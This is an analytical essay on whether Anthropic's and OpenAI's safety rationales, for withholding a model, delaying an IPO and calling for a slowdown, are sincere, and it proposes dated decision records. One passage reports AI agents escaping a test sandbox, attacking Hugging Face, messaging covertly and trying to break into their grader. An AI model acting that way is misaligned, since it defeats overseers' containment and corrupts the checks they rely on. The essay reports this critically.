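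Anthropic's defenders can say that it named a condition in April and released a model when it had met the condition. But on 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built robust enough safeguards, and a week later it called its own robust enough. It's hard to believe that Anthropic built and tested them in seven days. Perhaps it meant on 2 June that it could not yet stop attackers without also blocking honest security work. Fable 5's classifiers are too blunt to do that either. Even so, the statement would have misled most readers about how close a release was.

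The timing of the release hardly helps decide between hacking and compute as the reason for withholding the model. Anthropic made new deals for compute while it was developing the safeguards. It also charged less than half as much for the new model, which suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the new model was cheaper to run. So by June Anthropic had made progress on both the condition in its leaked draft and the one in its announcement.

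Suppose an investigator thinks a release in June was 70% likely whether Anthropic had been waiting for safeguards or for compute. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the release should not change the investigator's mind. If the safeguards had been ready but no new compute had arrived, a release might have been 60% likely under the hacking reason and 15% likely under the compute reason, a ratio of 4 in favour of the hacking reason. (These numbers are also illustrative.) If the compute had arrived and Anthropic had released the model without good safeguards, the evidence would have strongly favoured the compute reason. Because the safeguards and the compute arrived together, people on each side could say in June that events had proved them right.

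Two details of the June release are more useful than its date.

The first is how Anthropic rationed Fable 5. Subscribers could use it at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would have to pay for their use until the company had enough capacity. So compute was limiting access in June, as Anthropic said. But this also shows that a company can ration a scarce model by charging for it, without withholding it from everyone. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview in April to anyone willing to pay $125 per million tokens, so a shortage of compute alone does not explain well why it didn't.

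The other is that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model at the same price. Both should use about the same compute per request, so neither compute nor price explains why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for chosen partners. The hacking reason does, because the lifted safeguards are the main difference between the two. The restriction has also lasted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that an upgraded Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners, and in October Anthropic set up three levels of access that security teams could apply for.

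This is good evidence that Anthropic cared about hacking in June, but weaker evidence about April. The months after June are harder to interpret because the government had become involved. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported that Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide in mid-June after an American export control order. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It later restored access, but from then on avoiding a second order was another reason to restrict Mythos 5.

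The critics' best argument is that Anthropic's safety reasons, even if sincere, keep producing policies that suit its business. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, makes this argument while accepting that the company believes its own reasons and that the cautious release of Mythos may have been justified. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised to keep none. It said it needed the data to catch attackers and would not train models on it, but the data would also be extremely valuable for training. Anthropic also planned to secretly make Fable 5 worse at helping people build advanced language models, to avoid speeding up less careful developers, who are also its competitors. After criticism, it made this restriction visible to users.

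Self-deception would produce a pattern like this, but Stratechery chose its examples to make a point, as most commentators do. The pattern would be stronger evidence if someone had also counted the exceptions. One obvious exception is the refusal that led to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, since it put government contracts at risk.

On balance Anthropic probably did withhold Mythos partly because of hacking, and the running costs probably made the decision easier. Whether it would have withheld a cheap Mythos is still unknown, but three documents would have gone a long way towards answering the question if Anthropic had published them in April:

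- A capacity forecast, giving the chip-hours that a general release would have needed each month and the chip-hours that were free. If there was enough to spare, compute was not the reason. If there was far too little, Anthropic could not have released the model widely at that price, whatever it thought about hacking. Amodei's "very tiny fraction" would then have had a numerator and a denominator.
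- The standard that the safeguards had to meet, followed by dated test results. Readers could then have seen whether the safeguards passed shortly before 9 June or had been good enough for weeks while the company waited for something else.
- The internal paper on which the leadership decided, with the name of the team that proposed the restriction and a view on what to do if running costs fell.

Anthropic would have had good reasons to withhold some of this, because competitors would like to know its capacity. But in April it had already published cryptographic hashes of flaws that nobody had repaired yet. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and anyone who sees the document later can use the hash to check that its owner has not changed it. Anthropic could likewise have published a hash of the decision paper on the same day and released the paper itself once the figures were out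 of date.

### How OpenAI came to put off its listing

When a company lists on a stock exchange, it sells shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering or IPO. The OpenAI case is mostly a question of dates:

- **30 January.** Fortune (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was preparing to list in the last quarter of 2026.
- **4 May.** Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, favoured waiting until 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* (2026). The company had missed growth targets and had committed $600 billion to infrastructure. Altman wanted to list in 2026.
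- **8 June.** The company said it had confidentially submitted a draft of its prospectus to the American regulator. In OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), it added that it had not decided on timing, and that a listing might be a while off because some things it wanted to do were likely easier as a private company. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported that banks were working on a possible listing as soon as the autumn.
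- **25 June.** The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* summarises the report, for which the newspaper cited three people involved in the discussions.
- **19 August.** Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026).
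- **12 September.** Fortune published an interview in which Altman ruled out 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety", this would be an ill-advised moment to go public.

In June, the New York Times reported financial reasons for the delay. Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, and private investors had last valued OpenAI at $730 billion. His advisers offered him a choice between listing in 2027 at that valuation and listing sooner at a lower one, and he rejected anything under $1 trillion. OpenAI was losing a lot of money, and ChatGPT's user count had stalled at about 900 million.

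The advisers also had a recent warning in the shares of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which had gone public earlier that month. PitchBook (2026) records that the shares were first sold at $135, rose as high as $225.64 within three trading sessions, and had fallen to $147.11 by 23 June. Two days later, news broke that OpenAI might delay its listing.

### What Altman's reason can explain

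The September worries about safety cannot have caused a delay that OpenAI was already leaning towards eleven weeks earlier. By August its finance chief, Friar, was telling staff to expect a listing in 2027. In September Altman only ruled out what chance remained of an earlier one. Suppose an informed outsider would have put the chance of a 2026 listing at 15% after Friar's remark. Altman's safety reason can then explain at most the removal of that 15%.

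In August, Friar had also left open an earlier listing "if our business continues to inflect", meaning roughly if growth picked up, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. That condition is commercial, and the business news at the time was poor. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, reported that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. So by September an early listing may have been unlikely for reasons that had nothing to do with safety.

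Altman nevertheless has a reasonable defence. He said in the interview that OpenAI would list when the business was ready and the moment in society was right. He did not claim that safety had caused the delay from the start. He also explained how a listing could get in the way of safety. He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders, and that it had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels of capability. A listed company that announced such a pause would probably see its shares fall the same day. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he is happy to do the safety work "as a private company", which fits OpenAI's remark on 8 June that some things would be easier while it was private.

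That remark helps him only a little, because OpenAI did not say what the things were. They might have included a pause in development, but also acquisitions or another expensive year of building data centres. American securities law limits what a company may say before it offers shares, which is a fair excuse for the vagueness, but the statement still fits almost any reason OpenAI might give later.

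Circumstances had also changed by September. AI agents had broken into websites, including Hugging Face's, which hosts AI models. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Amodei called for slower development on the day the interview came out. Altman may well have taken safety more seriously as a reason to wait than he had in June, even if he first put off the listing because of the price.

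Altman may also have had a more personal reason. Rogelberg, in *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*, records how little he had looked forward to running a public company. This is evidence against the charge that he invented his reluctance in September. It is also another explanation unrelated to safety, although it is hard to reconcile with the report that in the spring he had pushed for a 2026 listing.

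The announcement was a weak costly signal. OpenAI had raised $122 billion from private investors in March, and Friar told staff that this gave the company flexibility. If its leaders expected a better price in 2027, they had a financial reason to wait. Altman gave up something only if OpenAI could have listed in late 2026 on terms he would otherwise have accepted, and nobody has shown that it could. The announcement also helped OpenAI compete by putting pressure on Anthropic, which was preparing its own listing.

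The June report has weaknesses that count in Altman's favour. It relies on three unnamed people, who may have known about the advisers' presentation but not everything Altman was weighing. Advisers on share sales naturally talk about price. If Altman had also raised safety with a few colleagues in June, those three people might never have heard about it. The public record therefore shows that price was reported as a reason before safety was, but it can't show that safety played no part.

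OpenAI's next steps will be better evidence of its motive than anything it has said so far. Altman's reason will be much more credible if investors offer a trillion dollars and OpenAI still declines because the safety work is unfinished, and much less credible if it lists as soon as the price recovers, with no agreement among companies or governments on how to handle the risks. Altman made this harder to judge because he spoke of what safety would require and how industry and governments could work together, but did not say what would have to change between 2026 and 2027 for OpenAI to list.

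Much of the evidence that would settle the matter probably exists already. The advisers' presentation from June and the board's minutes would show which reasons OpenAI considered and when safety first came up as a reason to wait. A written, dated price floor would show whether the company would have listed in 2026 if the market had been better. OpenAI could not have published a price floor in June without weakening its position with investors, but it could have given the documents to an outside auditor who would confirm the dates later. In September it could have published its safety conditions for a listing, which would have done it little harm if safety was the reason for the delay.

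## Building stronger AI, and calling for a slowdown, in the name of safety

Withholding a model and delaying a listing both look cautious, but AI companies also cite safety as their reason for building the most capable systems they can, which looks incautious. In September 2026, the heads of several of these companies cited safety again when they called for the whole industry to slow down. A company can sincerely hold both positions, and Dario Amodei has explained at length how he does. But reasons this broad can justify speeding up as easily as slowing down, so they can be tested only once someone works out what conduct they rule out.

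### Four reasons for building stronger systems

The simplest safety reason for building stronger AI is that researchers need powerful models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this reason to explain why a pause made little sense to him in 2023. He writes that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to work on such risks seemed to him like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models, he writes, offer a wealth of insight into what goes wrong.

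If a company really builds stronger models to study their safety, it should give its safety staff early access to its strongest models, for research that weaker models could not support. It should also become less eager to build the next model once it has one that misbehaves in the relevant ways. The reason would look false if most of the research used old models, or if the company kept saying it needed one more generation. Amodei's stated position fits the reason, since he now writes that the models are good enough to study and that researchers lack time.

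Another reason is that a careful company near the front can set standards for the rest. Amodei calls this a *race to the top*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and competes for staff by behaving responsibly. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

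This argument predicts that rivals will copy the leader's safeguards, and that the leader will sometimes give up part of its lead for safety. It would be false if rivals copied only the leader's products. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead, and its refusal of the Department of War's terms is a fair example. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't ahead. So the argument justifies being close to the front better than it justifies being first.

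Companies also argue that if they stop, someone worse will lead. Amodei worries about authoritarian states, above all China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company would want all of these whether it feared China leading in AI or simply disliked Chinese competitors, so they don't help much in telling the reasons apart. It is more useful to look at what a company does when China is far behind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that China already is, and that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress. If so, fear of China gives those two little reason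 to race each other.

Sam Altman gave a different reason in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023. He argued that building AGI sooner would probably make the transition more gradual, because there would be less of a *compute overhang*, meaning computing power that is available for AI but not yet used. For example, if the available chips double every year, developers who train a bigger model each year can use twice as much compute each time. If they all wait three years while chip production continues at that rate, their next model can use eight times as much compute as the last, and society has to absorb the change all at once.

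Someone who believes this should want AI to advance while chips are scarce and be wary of increasing their supply. A year later The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars to make more chips. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, and by May 2026 OpenAI had committed $600 billion to infrastructure.

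OpenAI can answer that only idle chips create an overhang, and that it puts its chips to work as soon as it gets them, many of them to serve customers. But those chips can later be switched to training models, so every new data centre makes the possible jump after any future pause bigger. Altman may have believed the argument in 2023 and changed his mind, which would not be dishonest. Still, the investment means that OpenAI can no longer use a shortage of hardware as its reason for building early.

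### The charge that these reasons excuse acceleration

Taken together, these reasons rarely give a company grounds to stop. A company with weak models can argue that it needs stronger ones to study, one that is behind can argue that it needs to catch up to have influence, and one that is ahead can argue that it needs to stay there to set the standards. Critics see this reasoning as an excuse that would come naturally to people who want to build AI anyway.

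Some history also supports them. Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and its much larger successor, GPT-3. In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes him arguing in 2019 that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, to extend its lead. People who expected a race then helped start it by building GPT-3, which helped persuade researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies that very large language models were worth the money.

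Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi and thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone, makes the same criticism of the "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to race towards better standards, which encourages other companies to do both. He thinks this would be worthwhile if the standards were high enough, but that they are woefully inadequate.

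Amodei's main reply is that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people train, test and hold back their systems, so a careful developer can lower the risk for everybody. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is the right kind of commitment, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him, and thezvi doubts that Anthropic would recognise such evidence.

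A better reply is that in September the strategy did lead its author to a conclusion he had not wanted in 2023, which was to go slower. The call for pacing is therefore important evidence about the older reasons too.

### The September call for pacing

*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In his 12 September essay, Amodei specified that it does not mean halting training. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

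One was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI. Amodei wrote that it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident in July. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

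He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, whatever other companies did, but did not make the same commitment to slow down.

Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Altman said that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. The laboratories would then move as fast as before, while outsiders saw less of their work.

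Critics offered other explanations for the calls to slow down. David Sacks, who had argued that an arranged slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage, also dismissed the calls as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the companies were courting investors before their listings and using safety to justify building a moat against smaller competitors. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's centre for testing AI models, pointed out that the companies had not asked for more oversight from that centre, preferring to choose their own evaluators.

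Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. He objected that Amodei was the wrong person to decide the pace because his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. This objection is stronger than the accusation of lying because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

A slowdown could also save money. If every company trains its next model a year later, each can put off an enormous expense without falling behind the others. This motive fits OpenAI, which was losing a lot of money, better than it fits Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, found that Anthropic owed about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. It would have to pay for those chips even if it trained fewer models, though it could use them to serve customers.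 Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it had little need to delay spending.

In brief replies to the critics, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been asking for regulation for years, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Pausing is an action, so it matters more than an essay. But OpenAI paused after its own agents had attacked another company, when its lawyers and engineers would have wanted a pause whatever they thought about the pace of AI.

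One of the harshest criticisms came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who shares the fear and left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the talk was a way to dissipate the political will that had built up to do something about AI.

### How far Alexander's defence reaches

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the widely read blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture clearly false, and gives three arguments.

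He begins with experts who have no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, also turned to warning about it. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and isn't worried. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

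This is very good evidence that the companies did not make up the danger, but much weaker evidence that they act on it, because some of the same witnesses deny that they do. Jacob Coxon, whom Alexander also cites, quit Anthropic in September because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". An investigator who trusts Coxon about the danger should also give some weight to what he says about Anthropic.

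Alexander also argues that the leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. The adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly kept asking how the proposal would help the company raise money and win.

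So Amodei did not invent his second and third steps to sell shares in 2026, because people around him were discussing something similar nine years earlier. Brockman's reaction shows, though, that the argument has to be made separately for each leader. It also can't explain the change in September, because Amodei already feared superintelligence when he was scaling up GPT-3, and still feared it in 2023 when he thought a pause made little sense. The faster progress and the July incident might explain the change, but Anthropic had also filed its first listing papers in June.

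Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb, because companies that describe their own product as a threat to humanity invite bans, lawsuits and frightened customers. Rolfes called the same behaviour genius. They disagree partly because they have different plots in mind. Scaring the public to sell software does seem a poor plan, but asking for rules that an industry leader can afford to follow and a start-up can't is an old strategy that sometimes works.

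The details of the proposed rules are better evidence about regulatory capture than estimates of how clever such a plan would be. A company that wanted to write its own rules would probably ask for a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. In his November essay, as quoted by thezvi, Amodei instead wanted states to stay free to go further in most areas, and said that obeying the new law should not shield AI companies from liability. Smaller companies could still find the rules more burdensome than Anthropic would, but a firm whose main aim was capture wouldn't ask for these terms.

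Alexander refutes the claim that the fear is fake. But a sincere belief doesn't prove that a particular decision followed from it. Amodei could be terrified of recursive self-improvement and still have chosen September because it suited the listing, or have asked for a slowdown he knew nobody would have to carry out. To test whether the fear drove these decisions, an investigator has to look at what Anthropic did.

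### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to people who may buy its shares, is a useful check on the essays. American law punishes misleading statements to investors, so a company has to be more careful in a prospectus than in a blog post.

In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. It will let in the evaluators, but the other measures have to apply across the industry. He says the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. The prospectus mentions the danger to humanity only briefly, and he thinks it plays down both that danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He is a critic summarising a very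 long document. Lawyers also list everything that might go wrong in these documents, so a warning about losing to rivals is partly routine.

Even so, the contrast with the essays is sharp. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued very carefully, if at all. In November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent it from running in full. Anthropic would be honest both in the essays and elsewhere if its real policy is to accelerate unless a rule stops everybody, but someone who read only the essays could easily miss that acceleration is the default.

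The prospectus also counts against one of the critics' theories, that the warnings are a way of telling investors how powerful the product is. If they were, the prospectus would be the obvious place for the most frightening ones, but Anthropic put those in essays for the general public and gave investors a calmer account. That looks less like hype than like adjusting its tone to its audience, which is also a fault.

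Anthropic also cannot easily blame its shareholders if it fails to slow down, because a single special share gives its founders, voting together, 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. They can accept a lower profit without anyone else's approval, though competition could still make that choice expensive.

Anthropic has since listed. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and expected trading to begin the next day. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81 billion, the most ever, and that the first day's closing price of about $97 valued the company at $1.3 trillion. Olson had expected a bigger sale at a higher valuation. About half of the institutions that applied got no shares, so the warnings did not frighten investors away. It is unknown whether they attracted any. People protested outside the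 exchange. Amodei pledged that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure.

Anthropic called for a slowdown but did not put off its own listing, whereas Altman had said safety made him delay his. Amodei's argument never required a delay. The sale left Anthropic with about $230 billion in cash, and the company has indicated that it probably won't sell new shares again for the foreseeable future. So a wish to impress buyers before the listing can't explain what it says about pacing from now on, though its founders and staff still own many shares. The critics who called its interest in pacing publicity will have been largely right if that interest fades now, but they will have a harder case to make if Anthropic holds back a model or a training run and gives up a significant part of its lead.

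### How fast Anthropic was moving

Two weeks before the listing, METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published the best available evidence about the pace of Anthropic's AI development. Its staff had worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, where they examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on compute and headcount, and internal surveys, and held about fifteen interviews. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

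The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many capability tests into one score. METR compared the score's rate of increase since October 2025 with its earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In about a year, Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the old pace. Considering all the evidence, METR's staff thought the speed had about doubled on well-specified tasks, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

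They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace. Most of this help came from AI assisting human researchers. Staff who used the best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. People answered them with little thought, and a faster programmer does not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

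The estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, but further automation could push the pace higher. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One possible explanation for the drop is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its later gains look larger than they were.

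Outsiders also can't see much of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out. Musk's version of pacing would be hard to verify because a company could release less and still speed up.

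The finding doesn't quite support the suggestion in many headlines that Amodei had asked others to slow down while his own company raced ahead. It confirms his first premise, that AI was speeding up AI research, and it mostly covers the months before he wrote. If Anthropic had worked at twice the old pace until mid-September and then dropped straight back to the old pace, its average over the twelve months to the end of October would have been (10.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 1) ÷ 12, or about 1.9 times the old pace. Nobody could have distinguished this from no slowdown at all using METR's headline figure.

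However, there is no sign that Anthropic slowed down in those six weeks. It trained three unreleased models over the summer and autumn, and finished the last in September or October. It may have begun that run before the essay. A company that wanted credit for slowing down could publish the planned and actual dates of its training runs, so that outsiders could see a delay and ask what caused it.

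Readers also have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was removed because it was commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He deserves some credit for stating the commercial reason himself. But both are reasons to remove the same pages, so readers can't tell from the redactions which mattered more.

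Anthropic's own account was less candid in one respect. In August it had published a report on the risks of its models, and it let METR read a fuller private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

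A company trying to excite investors would have rounded up to 2, so the understatement is evidence against hype. The lower figure fits better with a wish to stay below a threshold, or with ordinary scientific caution about an uncertain number.

Inviting METR in was itself a signal, but it is hard to estimate how much Anthropic gave up by sending it. Anthropic gave unusual access to an organisation inclined to criticise it, and received an embarrassing headline. But it also received independent confirmation, just before it sold shares, that its technology was improving twice as fast as before. McCandlish says the work began earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress, which makes it less likely that Anthropic arranged it for the listing.

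### Why "we will slow if others do" is hard to test

Anthropic has promised to slow down if its competitors have to do the same. In principle, an outsider could test this promise by waiting for the competitors to agree to slow down and then watching whether Anthropic does too. But American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and may prevent them from ever making this one.

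Holland & Knight explains that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, like an agreement among oil companies to pump less. If the court found that the agreement only restricted output, it would treat the agreement as illegal in itself, and a good safety reason probably wouldn't change that. If the restriction belonged to a legitimate joint project, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. So it matters a great deal whether companies agree to slow down together or to do safety research together while each sets its own timetable. An existing statute on cooperative research gives only partial protection. Amodei anticipated this problem and wrote that some kinds of coordination would need the government to mediate or to waive the restrictions.

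A lawsuit followed within a week. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Public statements of support are not themselves an agreement, so the subscribers would have to prove that one existed. But the suit gives every company a reason to say less about its plans, whatever its motives.

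It also makes the companies' behavior poor evidence of their motives. If they now slow down at about the same time, the subscribers can cite that as a sign of collusion, and if they don't, critics can cite it as a sign of insincerity. A sincere company that has taken legal advice and an insincere company with nothing to disclose will both stay vague about timetables, so an investigator can learn very little from vagueness.

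Meanwhile, a company loses almost nothing by making the promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 100 by slowing down alone but only 20 if all companies slowed down together, because none would fall behind. If the chance of a binding agreement is 5%, the expected loss from the promise is 1. Any company could accept that for a better reputation. The chance did look small in the autumn. President Trump rejected the slowdown, and Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

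A conditional promise becomes more informative when the company works to bring the condition about. It can lobby for a law that would bind it and everyone else, as Amodei has begun to do, and accept a strict version when a weaker one is on offer. It can give the government a draft of the agreement it wants permission to make, stating how long the delay would last and what level of capability would trigger it. It can also decide alone how long it will wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and keep to that whatever its rivals do. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps on its own towards the rules he was proposing, and hoped to formalise them. If Anthropic announced a short delay in advance and kept to it while OpenAI pressed ahead, that would be better evidence of its reasons than another essay.

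## Writing down the reasons before the decision

Any documents that could show why Anthropic withheld Mythos or why OpenAI put off its listing are private. A company that expects people to doubt its reasons for a decision can write a *decision record* before carrying it out. This is a dated document that gives the company's reasons, the alternatives and the conditions for reversing the decision. A few pages are enough. The date matters most, because it shows that the writers gave their reasons before they knew which explanation would be convenient.

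### What goes into the record

A good record has eight parts:

- The decision and its date. "We will not sell this model to the public before 1 June" is a decision, and "we are taking a cautious approach" isn't. The writers should add the date on which somebody first proposed it, so that readers can check whether the evidence came first.
- The evidence of risk, limited to the test results and incidents that the decision-makers knew about at the time. Anything they learn afterwards belongs in a later record.
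- The alternatives they rejected, with a reason for each. A company that withholds a model from everyone, when it could have sold it to customers whose identity it had checked, has to explain the extra step.
- The financial and competitive effects, meaning what the company expects to lose and what it expects to get back, so that readers can work out the net cost.
- Who gains. This covers the decision-makers' own shares and bonuses, and any team that would get the chips or staff that the decision frees.
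- The dissent, including the views of people who agreed with the decision for a different reason. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches of its scaling policy. Such a channel helps when somebody breaks a rule, but staff may also object to a decision that breaks none.
- The conditions for reversal, precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has met them.
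- A review date, when someone has to confirm or reverse the decision even if nothing has happened.

The decision-makers can also apply the same-decision test to themselves. Before they discuss the matter, each writes down whether they would choose the same course for the safety reason alone. They could easily lie, but their colleagues will read the answers, and later events may contradict them.

### Fixing the date in private

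A company may have good reasons to delay publishing a record, for instance if it describes a security flaw that nobody has repaired. It can still prove the record's age by publishing a hash of the file now, as Anthropic did for unrepaired flaws, and the file itself later. The company should first add a long random string to the file. Otherwise a competitor could guess the wording of a short record, hash each guess and see which one matched. If people don't trust the date on the company's own website, a time-stamping service can sign the hash together with the time it arrived.

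A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true or that it is the only one. A company could hash one record that gives hacking as the reason and another that gives a shortage of chips, then release whichever suited it. To rule this out, the company can number its records and include the hash of each one in the next, so that anyone who receives the series can see whether a record is missing.

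The company could also never release the file. It can rule this out by leaving a sealed copy with an auditor or a law firm, under a contract that requires the recipient to open it on a fixed date or as soon as the company gives a public reason for the decision. The recipient can confirm on the first day that all eight parts are there without judging any of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a fictional company, Ferrant, has finished a model called Osprey that is very good at hacking. Ferrant is also short of chips. On 2 March four executives decide to withhold the model, and they lodge this record with a law firm:

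- **Decision.** Ferrant will not sell Osprey to the public. Twelve partners will use it to repair software. The head of security proposed this on 19 February.
- **Evidence of risk.** Osprey broke into 14 of 20 practice networks, and the previous model broke into 3. Outside testers made 300 attempts to get Osprey's help with an attack, and 39 got past the safeguards.
- **Alternatives rejected.** Ferrant could charge a very high price, but criminals can pay. It could sell only to checked customers, but it has no way to check them yet.
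- **Financial and competitive effects.** A full release would need 900,000 chip-hours a month, and 300,000 are free. Selling those through a waiting list would bring in about $3 million a month, which Ferrant is giving up.
- **Who gains.** All four executives own shares, and publicity about a dangerous model could help a share sale planned for the autumn.
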